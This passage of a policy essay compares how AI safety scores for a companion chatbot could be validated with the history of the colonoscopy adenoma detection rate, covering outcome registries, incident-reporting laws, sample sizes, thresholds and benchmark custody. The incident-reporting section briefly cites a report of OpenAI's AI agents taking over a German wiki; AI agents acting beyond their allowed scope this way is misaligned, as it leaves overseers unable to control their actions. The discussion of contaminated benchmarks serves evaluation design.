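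The company shouldn't assume that dependence will fall to 5% again. The filter checks one reply at a time, much as CADe checks only the picture in front of it. A chatbot that greets a user warmly every morning and asks for every detail of their day might never write a reply the filter would stop, but the user could still become dependent over three months.

The company can test this without waiting three years for the true outcome. It randomly assigns users to the chatbot with or without the filter and gives them the dependence questionnaire after three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 5%, it needs about

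(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

users in each group. If dependence barely moves, the filter has improved the score without doing much for users. The company should then stop using the old link to predict what the filtered chatbot will do.

The company should also keep measuring the score with the filter off. If the unfiltered score falls from 90% to 84% over several releases while the filtered score stays at 95%, the model is getting worse and the filter is hiding the decline. That matters if the filter fails, or if the company later sells the model to a customer who runs it without one.

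Training the model to do better on the graded conversations needs the same check, though the comparison with CADe is less exact because a company can't turn off training as a clinic can turn off CADe for the next patient. The company should therefore keep a copy of the model from before the training and compare the two versions in real use. Training can also change replies that no grader reads, for better or worse, so the company should look at outcomes beyond dependence, such as whether distressed users still get support.

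The nearest AI counterpart to a doctor using CADe is a reviewer using an AI tool to flag suspicious conversations. Suppose reviewers find confirmed problems in 6% of conversations without the tool and 8% with it. The company could check whether the extra problems matter by mixing in 100 conversations with known, serious faults that develop slowly. If reviewers find 60 of these without the tool and 40 with it, the tool has raised their score while making them worse at finding the problems most likely to lead to harm.

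## Building outcome records for AI harms

A filter that blocks more bad replies, or a tool that helps reviewers flag more problems, is worth having only if fewer people come to harm, and checking this requires a record of who was harmed. Gastroenterologists could check the adenoma detection rate (ADR) against later cancers because they had legal permission to match colonoscopy records with cancer registries, which record every case regardless of who examined the patient. AI regulators have so far built systems for reporting individual incidents instead of registries like these.

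### Matching two sets of records

The Dutch screening programme keeps its colonoscopy and pathology results in one national database. Wisse, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *Post-colonoscopy colorectal cancers in a national fecal immunochemical test-based colorectal cancer screening*, started with 116,362 colonoscopies from 2014 to 2016. Doctors had found cancer in 9,978 of them. The researchers looked up the other 106,384 people in the national cancer registry and found 462 possible post-colonoscopy cancers. They discarded 21 that doctors had already diagnosed at the original examination and nine from after the study period, which left 432. Of these, 279 appeared within three years, so the share of cancers that the first colonoscopy failed to catch was

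279 / (9,978 + 279) ≈ 2.7%.

The registry included patients who never went back to the same hospital. Each doctor also learned at a yearly audit about the cancers among their own patients, which many doctors elsewhere never do.

Good records are of little use for this purpose until someone links them. The Czech Republic has a colonoscopy registry, a cancer registry and complete insurance claims, all under one national institute. Since its screening programme began in 2000, the incidence of colorectal cancer has fallen by about 32% and deaths by about 50%. Although 653,825 colonoscopies were on file, Suchanek, Ambrozova and colleagues (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic*, had only totals and did not match individuals across the registries. They conclude that they can't determine how much of the fall is due to screening.

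Researchers can also start from the harm and work backwards. *Rates of new or missed colorectal cancers after colonoscopy* (2007) identified people in Ontario newly diagnosed with colorectal cancer, then searched hospital and insurance data for a colonoscopy in the preceding three years. An AI researcher could similarly look for earlier chatbot use among people starting treatment for depression, but only if chatbot companies had kept usage records that the researcher could search.

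### Why a cancer appeared late

Linkage shows that a cancer appeared after a clear examination, but not why. In 2018 an international panel standardised how reviewers identify the likely explanation, in Rutter, Beintaris and colleagues' *World Endoscopy Organization Consensus Statements on Post-Colonoscopy and Post-Imaging Colorectal Cancer*. If more than four years have passed since the last colonoscopy, reviewers call the cancer "likely new". Otherwise they check whether the doctor saw an advanced adenoma in the same part of the bowel. If not, they conclude that the doctor possibly missed a growth, and they note whether the examination was adequate, meaning that the doctor reached the far end of a clean bowel. If the doctor did see one, they conclude either that it was not removed or that the doctor probably removed it incompletely.

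Several groups have published such reviews. *A national audit of 1724 post-colonoscopy colorectal cancers* (Burr, Beaton and colleagues, 2025) covered English hospitals. *Colorectal cancers soon after colonoscopy* (Robertson, Lieberman and colleagues) used slightly different rules on 58 North American patients, all of whom had previously had adenomas. The American College of Gastroenterology's *What are the Causes of Post-Colonoscopy Colorectal Cancer?* summarises a review of more than 500 cancers in a US community population.

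| Review | Missed | Seen but not fully removed | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisse and colleagues (Netherlands) | 53% | 38% | 7% |
| Burr and colleagues (England) | 86% | 14% | None, by design |
| Robertson and colleagues (North America) | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| American College of Gastroenterology (US) | 53% | 9% | 38% |

The share of "new" cancers depends mostly on the length of follow-up. The English audit stopped at 48 months, so none of its cancers could count as new. If the US review had also stopped at 48 months, its shares would have been about 85% missed and 15% not fully removed, almost the same as in England. The Dutch figures differ more, possibly because people with a positive stool test have more advanced adenomas, and a cancer near a removed adenoma usually counts as an incomplete removal.

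Reviews differ even more on whether the examination was adequate. Burr and colleagues attributed 68% of the cancers they reviewed to a miss in an adequate examination and 18% to a miss in an inadequate one. Another British review, *Causes of Post-colonoscopy Colorectal Cancers Based on World Endoscopy Organization System*, found 27% and 58%. Record-keeping may be one reason, since an examination counts as inadequate if the doctor reached the far end of the colon but did not document it.

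Even with fixed rules, Robertson and colleagues' two main reviewers agreed on only 78% of cases. Rutter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their scheme. They give the example of a cancer found five years after a doctor removed an advanced adenoma, which the scheme classifies as new even though the doctor may have left some of the adenoma behind. They advise against using the categories to hold individual doctors accountable or to support legal cases.

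The reviews are still valuable because they reveal failures that the ADR can't measure. In the Dutch study, 85 of the 432 cancers occurred in patients who did not get their next procedure in time after a colonoscopy that the doctor couldn't finish or that found a growth needing later removal. Prompt follow-up would have cut the three-year figure from 2.7% to 2.0%. Burr and colleagues judged 69% of the English cancers avoidable, and traced 27% to causes outside the procedure, such as administrative errors and decisions about care. Pushing doctors to find more adenomas would not have addressed these failures.

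### Sorting late AI harms

An AI company could sort late harms in much the same way.

| Late cancer | Late AI harm | Companion-chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The fault was in the released model, but tests did not find it | The chatbot belittles friends after weeks of conversation, and the company tested only short conversations |
| Seen but not fully removed | The company knew of the fault and left it or fixed it badly | A filter blocks insults about friends, but the chatbot still sulks when the user goes out |
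| New | A later update, feature or kind of use introduced the fault | A memory feature added a year after release makes the chatbot possessive |

Reviewers of AI harms can replay the conversation on the released model if the company kept a copy, whereas a doctor can't re-examine a bowel as it was four years ago. If the old model also belittles the user's friends, the fault was there at release, so the reviewers don't need an arbitrary four-year rule. They then search the company's test results and complaints from before the harm. If the fault appears there, the company knew about it. Otherwise the tests missed it, and the reviewers should note whether any test covered that kind of conversation.

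The company has to keep each version of the model, along with the instructions, filters and stored memories that went with it. It should also replay each conversation many times, because a chatbot's replies vary. If 100 replays produce no bad reply, the old model could still produce one up to about 3% of the time.

Depression in a chatbot user is harder to trace to its cause than bowel cancer is. A bowel cancer certainly came from a growth in the bowel, but a user may become depressed for a reason other than the chatbot, such as losing a job. Reviewers who read only depressed users' chat histories will find faults in many of them, but they would find faults in other users' histories too. The company should therefore include histories from similar users who stayed well, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the chatbot belittled users' friends in 30% of the depressed users' histories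 and 28% of the others', that fault is unlikely to explain much of the depression.

### Incident reporting in December 2026

One of the two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants (European Commission, *Article 73*). Providers must report a serious incident to national authorities once they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. The definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes death, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems has moved to 2 December 2027, so authorities will probably receive few such reports before then. A companion chatbot may never come under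 this duty, because companionship isn't one of the Act's high-risk categories.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, summarised in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, gives the details. After a first report, the company must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, notes that companies must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a way to report them.

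American duties are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, the most powerful kind. These include loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Duties under New York's similar RAISE Act are due to start in January 2027. Older medical-device rules apply to a chatbot only if the company sells it to diagnose or treat illness.

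| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and code | Makers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, including major security breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a security breach; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
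| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| US medical-device rules | Manufacturers, to the Food and Drug Administration | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
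| AI Incident Database | Anyone, to volunteer editors | Harms and near-harms, mostly from news stories | No deadline |
| OECD incident monitor | Software that scans the news | Incidents and hazards in news stories | No deadline |

The EU duties are already producing reports, but not yet a full count. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes OpenAI's report to the Commission after its AI agents took over a German wiki. The event did not clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, and the Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under. Hennis also notes that the code of practice requires companies to take account of near misses, which the Act does not mention. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, according to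 a news story summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Even a complete count of incidents would be only half of what a researcher needs, because

rate of harm = people harmed / (people exposed × years of exposure).

By act legal's count, the code of practice lists nine kinds of information to report about each incident, including the victims, the chain of events and the model's part in it. It doesn't list the number of people who used the model. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a chatbot with more reports is more dangerous or just has more users. Researchers also need the rate of the same harm among people who did not use the chatbot.

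Slow harms may not appear in incident reports at all. Suppose 4,000 of a chatbot's million users would start treatment for depression in a given year anyway, and the chatbot raises that number by half, to 6,000. None of the 6,000 could tell whether the chatbot was the reason they needed treatment, and neither could their doctors. The company might receive 30 complaints, investigate each one, and reasonably conclude that it couldn't establish a causal link. Diffuse harms are even less visible. If an employer never advertises a job because of AI, there is no incident to report.

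Incident databases capture harms that stand out better than harms that develop slowly. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of medical-device problems revealed failures linked to patients' race, and how this finding influenced later guidance on whom to include in trials. Regulators should therefore keep incident reporting as a source of warnings. For slow harms, Weidinger and colleagues call for monitoring after release and studies that follow people over time.

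### A registry for the companion chatbot

An outcome registry records true outcomes in a form that researchers can link to earlier exposure. A registry for the companion chatbot would need four sets of records.

| Record | Who holds it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The company | For each user and month: model version, days and hours of use, and whether memory and filters were on |
| Treatment | Health service or insurer | Start date of any new treatment for depression |
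| Social contact | Outside research body | Lubben questionnaire at the start and after 30 and 36 months |
| Identity | Independent linkage office | Names and dates of birth, stored apart from everything else |

The exposure record has to include the model version because users rarely stay on one. Someone who spends ten months on version 3 and eight months on version 4 contributes 0.83 person-years to the first and 0.67 to the second. If the user then starts treatment, researchers using a simple analysis would attribute the harm to version 4, although it may have built up during the months on version 3. They should also test whether risk rises with total past use of each version. Monthly usage totals are enough for this, and they reveal much less about users than the conversations would.

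To protect privacy, the linkage office gives each person a random code and tells the company and the health service which code belongs to whom. The company and the health service send the researchers only codes and data. The company never learns who is in treatment, the health service never learns who uses the chatbot, and the researchers never see a name. The researchers should also avoid publishing results for very small groups, in which neighbours or colleagues might recognise someone.

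Joining the registry should be a separate choice at sign-up, so that people who refuse can still use the chatbot. Fedewa and colleagues explain that New Hampshire's colonoscopy registry enrols only patients and doctors who consent, and that trained staff match each growth to its pathology report. But people who are withdrawing from others may be less willing to join. The company could check for this by using anonymous totals to compare how much participants and non-participants use the chatbot. If heavy users mostly refuse, the registry will probably underestimate the harm.

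A registry for lost jobs would have to track employers instead of users. It would record when each employer adopted an AI system and for which occupations, and link those dates to payroll and vacancy records. Graduates whom nobody hired would not appear in the payroll records, so researchers would measure the harm as a shortfall in new hires relative to similar employers that adopted AI later.

### Who gets the chatbot first

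The hardest part of the design is finding a fair comparison group, because people who choose a companion chatbot may already be lonelier than those who don't. At launch, when a company often can't serve everyone at once, it can invite people to join a waiting list and pick at random who gets access immediately and who gets it a year later. Because both groups wanted the chatbot and were assigned at random, differences between them in the first year are due to access or chance.

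Delaying access for one year can't reveal harm that takes three years to appear, and few people would wait three years for access. Once everyone has access, the company could continue the trial by randomly assigning users to different versions, for example by giving half of them a version that encourages them to see friends. That would show whether the feature reduces late harm, but not whether having the chatbot is better than not having it.

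Releasing the chatbot region by region is easier to organise, but people in the same region share doctors, employers and local news. Suppose the company randomises 20 regions with 2,400 participants each, and results within a region have a correlation of only 0.001. The usual correction divides the sample by

1 + 2,399 × 0.001 ≈ 3.4,

so 48,000 people provide as much information as about 14,000 independent ones. Recruiting more people in the same regions doesn't help much, because the total can never exceed 20 / 0.001 = 20,000. Comparing each region with itself before and after the launch reduces the problem, but randomising individuals is better when the company can do it.

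### How large the registry must be

For a study of when people come to harm, precision depends on the number of events, not directly on the number of people. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.5 requires

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.5)² ≈ 191 events.

The company's specification assumed that 4% of the comparison group would become isolated or start treatment for depression within three years, or about 14 per 1,000 person-years. Medical records don't show isolation, so a study that relied on them would count fewer events. Suppose the average across both groups is 4 per 1,000 person-years. The study then needs

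191 / 0.004 ≈ 48,000 person-years,

or 8,000 people in each group followed for three years. If surveys added isolation and brought the rate up to 14, about 14,000 person-years would do.

The requirement rises steeply for smaller effects.

| Hazard ratio to detect | Events needed | Person-years at 4 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 16,000 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 48,000 |
| 1.25 | 630 | 157,000 |
| 1.1 | 3,450 | 860,000 |

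A study sized by these figures has a 20% chance of missing the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detection for safety studies, which requires 316 events, or 79,000 person-years, for a hazard ratio of 1.5.

The study also needs more participants if some people don't follow their assignment. Suppose a fifth of those given access never use the chatbot, and a fifth of those on the waiting list use an equally harmful rival. If either chatbot multiplies the risk by 1.5, the first group's risk is 1.4 times that of non-users and the second group's is 1.1 times. The ratio between the groups falls to 1.4 / 1.1 ≈ 1.27, and the study needs about 540 events instead of 191. Dropping people who didn't follow their assignment would spoil the random comparison, so the company should enrol more people from the start.

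A popular product could meet any of these targets. A million participants would provide 48,000 person-years in less than three weeks, but the data would be useless for studying a slow harm, because nobody would have used the chatbot long enough for the harm to develop.

### Too few models to compare

A registry of this size could show whether one chatbot harms its users, but it could not validate the graded-conversation score. That score rates a whole version of a chatbot, so each version provides only one pair of numbers, its score and its rate of harm. The Kaiser and Polish studies compared hundreds of doctors, whereas a regulator might find only eight companion chatbots with enough users to study.

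If the correlation between chatbots' scores and their rates of harm were 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.36 to 0.62 with 136 chatbots, the number of doctors in the first Kaiser study. With eight chatbots, it would run from about −0.32 to 0.89, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a better score went with more harm or less. By following more users, they could measure each chatbot's rate of harm more precisely, but they would still have only eight chatbots to compare.

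The real number may be smaller still, since many products run on the same underlying models. If 12 chatbots came from three model families, four from each, and results within a family had a correlation of 0.6, they would be worth only

12 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 4.3

independent chatbots. Doctors also share teachers and hospitals, but not to this extent.

Pooling data across companies would help if they all measured the score and the outcome in the same way. A regulator could require this, much as national screening programmes give hospitals common definitions. Companies may resist because a shared registry would let outsiders rank their products. Even with full cooperation, pooling would add only a few independent models a year.

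Variation between users of the same chatbot is a better source of numbers. The company could have a grader score a random sample of the replies each user received, then link that score to the user's outcome. Thousands of users would then have different scores, as the Polish doctors had different ADRs. But lonely users may prompt more clinging replies, which would make the replies look more harmful than they are. To correct for this, the company can randomly assign users to warmer and cooler versions and compare the groups. The result would show whether fewer clinging replies from this chatbot mean less isolation. Another company could not safely assume the same of its own chatbot until someone had repeated the study there.

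## Setting thresholds, protecting the metric and retiring it

A registry takes at least three years to show whether a chatbot isolates its users, but a regulator has to decide long before then what score the chatbot needs for release. Gastroenterologists were in a similar position in 2002, when they set a minimum adenoma detection rate (ADR) without evidence from cancer records. They have raised it twice since.

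### From 20% to 35%

| Year | Minimum (men / women) | Examinations that count | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 20% (25% / 15%) | Most examinations from age 50 | Just below the average in screening studies |
| 2006 | Unchanged | First-time screening only | The 20% came from studies of screening |
| 2015 | 25% (30% / 20%) | First-time screening only | The first Kaiser study found less cancer at higher rates |
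| 2024 | 35% (40% / 30%) | Screening, surveillance and diagnostic, from age 45 | The second Kaiser study and rising national rates |

The changes from 2006 onwards came from a joint task force of the American College of Gastroenterology (ACG) and the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE). Rex recounts that the task force raised the minimum to 25% in response to the first Kaiser study. That study found no threshold, so it supported a higher minimum but not 25% in particular.

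By 2018 the great majority of doctors met the 25% minimum, so it identified few who needed help. ASGE links the increase to 35% to recent evidence and to the inclusion of patients aged 45 to 49. These younger patients have slightly fewer adenomas than older patients, so including them would, on its own, call for a lower minimum. Healio's *New ACG, ASGE quality indicators for colonoscopy include 3 key updates* (2024) lists the lower age and the higher threshold together as changes to the definition.

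The real increase was probably less than ten percentage points, because counting every examination tends to raise the rate. By Lee's figures, 35% under the new definition is equivalent to roughly 28% under the old one, though the difference was smaller in other comparisons.

Schoenfeld (2024), in *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*, cautions that the task force set its targets by consensus, without a specialist in grading evidence, and that its members' opinions may have influenced those targets. The task force's choice of 35% is defensible, but the Polish finding of no clear benefit above 26% remains unexplained.

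Anderson told GI & Hepatology News that the recommended minimum may rise again, to 45%, because better technology and technique keep raising detection rates. Better technology alone is a poor reason to raise it. If the extra adenomas found by computer-aided detection (CADe) are mostly harmless, a higher minimum would push doctors to buy the software without protecting more patients. A minimum tied to the average also rises whenever the average does, whether or not patients benefit.

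### Minimum, target and payment formula

Suppose three doctors have ADRs of 24%, 36% and 52%. With a minimum of 35%, only the first would be sent for retraining. With a target of 50%, close to the "aspirational threshold" that Rex discusses, the second would have something to aim for, with no penalty for missing it. With a payment formula based on ADR, all three would be paid different amounts.

A payment formula needs the most evidence, because it assumes that a higher score means better care across the whole range it rewards. If raising the score above 26% does nothing for patients, a minimum of 25% is still sensible, but a formula that pays for every point up to 60% would waste money and encourage doctors to hunt for tiny growths.

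Even a minimum needs to allow for chance. A hospital could review any doctor whose measured rate is below 35%, but penalize only those whose whole margin of error is below 35%. For a doctor with 200 examinations, that means a measured rate of about 28% or less.

### Why Medicare dropped the ADR

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, adjusts doctors' pay through its Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs MIPS, used to include the ADR in it. In 2017, CMS's *Measure #343* defined the ADR as the share of patients aged 50 or over in whom a screening colonoscopy found an adenoma or a cancer. CMS classed it as an outcome measure, although the outcome that matters to patients is later cancer.

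In 2019 CMS decided to remove the measure from 2020 onwards. The Hospitalist's *Adenoma detection rate removed from 2020 MIPS, or was it?* lists the agency's six reasons and the medical societies' reply to each. Three gastroenterologists wrote the article to explain the societies' campaign, so it gives the societies' side.

Two of CMS's reasons concerned patient mix. It argued that income, diet and location could affect a doctor's ADR, and that a doctor with high-risk patients could miss adenomas and still score well. The societies replied that the ADR covers only average-risk patients with clean bowels, and that studies had found no effect on it from patients' socioeconomic status or the ratio of men to women.

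The societies were right that the definition already dealt with some of the agency's examples, such as poor bowel preparation. But they went too far on sex, since their own targets were ten points higher for men than for women. Suppose two equally skilled doctors each find adenomas in 40% of men and 30% of women. If 70% of one doctor's patients are men and 30% of the other's are, their ADRs are

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 37%

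0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 30 = 33%.

With a minimum of 35%, one passes and the other fails. The societies offered to help develop rates standardised for age and sex, which would have removed much of this problem.

CMS also called the ADR an "incidence measure", meaning that it depends on which patients have adenomas, not on how well the doctor examines them. The evidence is strongly against this. Rates varied widely between doctors in the first Kaiser study, and the Swiss doctors' average rate rose once they knew about the stopwatch.

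The agency's best argument was that MIPS treated an ADR of 100% as the best possible care, which no doctor can reach because some patients have no adenomas. An earlier programme had avoided this problem by giving doctors credit simply for reporting their ADR. The societies agreed that 100% was impossible but pointed out that CMS had already changed its scoring for blood pressure and diabetes to give full marks at 90%. The agency could have done something similar for the ADR, although it would have had to choose a level for full marks, and the evidence doesn't show what that level should be.

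The other two reasons concerned the measure's place in the programme. CMS wanted quality measures to match its cost measures, and it wanted a new ADR measure but would not keep the old one in the meantime. The societies had the better case here. CMS had begun scoring doctors on the cost of screening colonoscopies in 2019, so when it removed the ADR a year later, it was rewarding cheaper examinations without measuring how carefully doctors searched.

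CMS was therefore right that the raw ADR was a bad basis for pay, but wrong that it was a poor indicator of quality. Correcting for patient mix and changing the scoring would have been better than removing the measure. The societies also had an interest in the result, since they owned the measure.

### How it came back

Professional registries kept using the ADR. The National Quality Forum's *CQMC Gastroenterology Workgroup Web Meeting 1* (2022) reports that GIQuIC, a registry backed by the two societies, split it into separate measures for men and women. One workgroup member said instead that the measure was removed because too few doctors had taken part for CMS to set benchmarks. The number who reported it each year between 2014 and 2021 ranged from seven to 900. Another member cautioned that the yearly improvement in scores might reflect more attention to reporting, not better examinations.

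The workgroup's co-chairs recommended keeping the measure anyway. The Core Quality Measures Collaborative's *Consensus Core Set* (2023), a list for programmes that pay for quality, kept it, with a note that nobody should expect 100%.

The ADR then returned to a standard Medicare scheme. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2025 Finalized Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) Value Pathways* (2024) includes the ADR in a new set of measures for gastroenterologists, again as an outcome measure. CMS's *2026 Finalized MVPs Guide* (2025) keeps it and lists it beside the colonoscopy cost measure, as the societies had wanted. Scores from 2026 will affect payments in 2028. ASGE's *CMS Approves GIQuIC as a Qualified Clinical Data Registry* (2026) confirms that doctors can report through the registry.

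Doctors in this scheme choose four quality measures from the list, and those with a poor ADR can report something else, so the published rates will probably look better than the profession's real average. Private insurers add to the pressure. *What CMS colorectal cancer screening policy change means for ASC reimbursement*, in Becker's ASC Review, presents an ADR of at least 35% as part of a clinic's case for higher fees, so a minimum standard is starting to work as a payment formula.

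### Using a metric before anyone has validated it

A regulator can use an unvalidated metric as long as the consequences are in proportion to the evidence.

| Use | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Private feedback to developers | A plausible causal path from metric to harm |
| Closer inspection of products that score badly | A plausible path and a reliable measurement |
| Temporary limits on release | Evidence for the early steps of the path, and a study of the true outcome under way |
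| Fines, payments or permanent approval | Evidence that improving the metric reduces the harm |

A regulator should also be more cautious when a developer can improve a score only by changing how the product treats people, because the change itself can cause harm. Before 2010, doctors who tried to improve their adenoma detection rate (ADR) mostly searched more carefully during colonoscopies, which carries little risk. But to suppress extra heartbeats, doctors used drugs that killed some of their patients.

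On this scale, the companion-chatbot measures could support at most temporary limits if an outcome study were under way, because the evidence covers only the early steps of the causal path.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal system for relying on a proxy provisionally. It introduced accelerated approval in 1992, when patients with AIDS were dying while they waited for long trials. The process has three steps:

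1. A company shows that its drug for a serious disease improves a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients.
2. The FDA lets the company sell the drug on condition that it completes a confirmatory study.
3. If the study shows a benefit, the approval becomes permanent. If it fails, or the company doesn't carry it out properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

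The system has brought effective drugs to patients years earlier, particularly for HIV and cancer, but many of the promised studies have been late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications approved this way still had incomplete studies, and 35 of those had at least one study past its original deadline.

Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In the original trial, 36% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% on placebo. The confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found no clear difference in births before 35 weeks (11.0% on the drug, 11.5% on placebo) or in the babies' health. The company contested withdrawal, and the FDA did not complete it until 2023, four years after the failed trial.

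Some confirmatory studies rely on another proxy. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA made 29 of the approvals permanent, companies withdrew 10, and 7 were still undecided. Only 20 of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA based many of the permanent approvals on how long a tumour took to start growing again, which doesn't always predict how long patients live.

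In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to insist that a confirmatory study be under way before approval, required progress reports every six months and simplified the process for withdrawing approval. An AI regulator should copy all three changes and also make approval lapse if the study is late. The FDA has to act to end an approval, so the company benefits from delay. Automatic expiry would give it a reason to finish the study on time.

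One weakness of the comparison is that a drug's chemical formula stays the same during its confirmatory study, while a chatbot company may replace its model several times before the three-year results arrive.

### How AI rules use test results

Existing AI rules mostly use numbers to trigger further duties.

| Rule | What is measured | Consequence | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Computation used in training, above 10²⁵ operations | The model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its maker must evaluate it | Legislators; the Commission can change it |
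| California, SB 53 | Capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe | The developer follows its own published framework | Each large developer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons | The model needs stronger safeguards before release | OpenAI |
| California, SB 243 | Times a companion chatbot refers a user to a crisis service | The operator reports the yearly total from July 2027 | No level |

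The EU's computation threshold is a crude but reasonable proxy for deciding which models to examine more closely, and a company can argue that its model is an exception. The threshold would be a bad way to decide whether a model is safe.

Developers that set their own levels can also relax them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify such changes but doesn't prevent them.

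A developer also has to decide what to do when its tests are inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model had reached the capability level that required them, but its tests could not rule that out. A rule that required proof of danger would not have triggered the safeguards.

These frameworks focus on catastrophes, so they offer little protection against lasting isolation. SB 243 is closer to the companion-chatbot example, but its count of referrals is ambiguous. If referrals rise from 1,000 to 2,000, the chatbot may have more distressed users or may have become better at recognising distress. California sets no target for the number, which is sensible because a company could meet one by making its chatbot refer too few or too many people.

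### Protections and what they cost

**Independent custody.** An outside body should write the test conversations, keep them secret and run the test, so that the company can't train its model on them. In January 2025, for example, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and could see most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. Outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's score alone whether that access had helped.

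The company can record the test conversations when the body sends them to its chatbot, so they may not stay secret once used. The body should therefore keep some in reserve. Suppose a chatbot scores 97% on 1,000 conversations from earlier tests and 91% on 1,000 new ones of the same kind. The six-point gap has a margin of error of about two points, so the earlier conversations have probably influenced training. The drawbacks are that the body has to pay for new conversations every time and the company learns less about what to fix.

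**Fixed definitions.** The body should publish its rules for counting and excluding conversations before each test. But fixed rules can preserve mistakes. The 2006 decision to count only first-time screening gave doctors a reason to relabel examinations, and the task force did not reverse it until 2024. When a definition changes, the body should publish scores under both versions for a year so that nobody mistakes the change for an improvement.

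Giving outside analysts the raw data to recalculate a score puts trade secrets and users' privacy at risk, so the analysts should work on secure computers and see real conversations only with users' consent.

**Random audits.** A regulator should require experiments on a random sample of the updates that pass. The drawback is that some users stay on an older version for a few months.

**Separating learning from penalties.** Rex reports that feedback alone raises doctors' ADRs. A company likewise needs to look for faults without fearing that every one it finds will count against it. It should have its own tests for finding them, while the regulator bases decisions on the outside body's test. The public will then see fewer of the faults, so the company should still have to disclose any that could cause death or serious injury.

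The regulator should keep partner metrics that reveal gaming, even when they seem dull. Each extra measure takes staff time, so regulators are tempted to remove them. ACG's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* describes a plan to drop one such measure from reports by hospitals and outpatient centres. The measure records whether they recommend the right interval before the next colonoscopy after a normal result, which helps to detect unnecessary repeat examinations. The plan would keep the rate of hospital visits within seven days of a colonoscopy, but that rate measures complications and wouldn't reveal patients returning years too early.

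The minimum adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy stayed the same for 13 years before its first increase, and for another nine before its second. Giving a threshold an expiry date forces someone to look at new evidence, but it also leaves companies less certain about future rules. The reviewers must be free to lower the threshold as well as raise it.

### When to retire a metric

Regulators have several reasons to stop using a metric. A study may find no link between the metric and the harm, a new tool may break the link, the test material may leak, or nearly every product may pass. Each calls for a different response. If nearly every product passes, a harder test or a higher threshold may be enough, but if the metric isn't linked to the harm, raising the threshold would only make companies work harder to improve an irrelevant score.

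A metric can also be unsuitable for one use and good for another. The ADR was a poor payment formula in 2019 but still useful as feedback, and Medicare could bring it back because registries had kept collecting it. A regulator that retires a chatbot score should likewise keep recording it for some years, so that researchers can compare it with late outcomes and the regulator has a record if it reinstates the score.

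### Could a threshold make things worse?

The main objection to thresholds is that they change behaviour for the worse. A company may put all its effort into reaching the pass mark and ignore harms that the test doesn't cover. Users may take a pass as proof of safety, and regulators may stop investigating once they have a number. If the metric has never been validated, the public could be worse off than with no threshold, because without one people would at least know that the product was untested.

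This is a good argument against treating a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker one against having a threshold at all. Without a threshold, a company can look at its results and then decide which of them matter. ADR targets were also set before the ADR was validated, and there is little sign that they did harm, though the ADR is harder to game than most AI safety scores.

A regulator can reduce the danger by treating a bad score as enough to delay a wider release, but a good score as only permission to proceed to the next check. A lonely person may then have to wait for a chatbot that would have helped, so a bad score on an unvalidated metric should lead to a smaller trial rather than a ban.

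### A protocol for the companion chatbot

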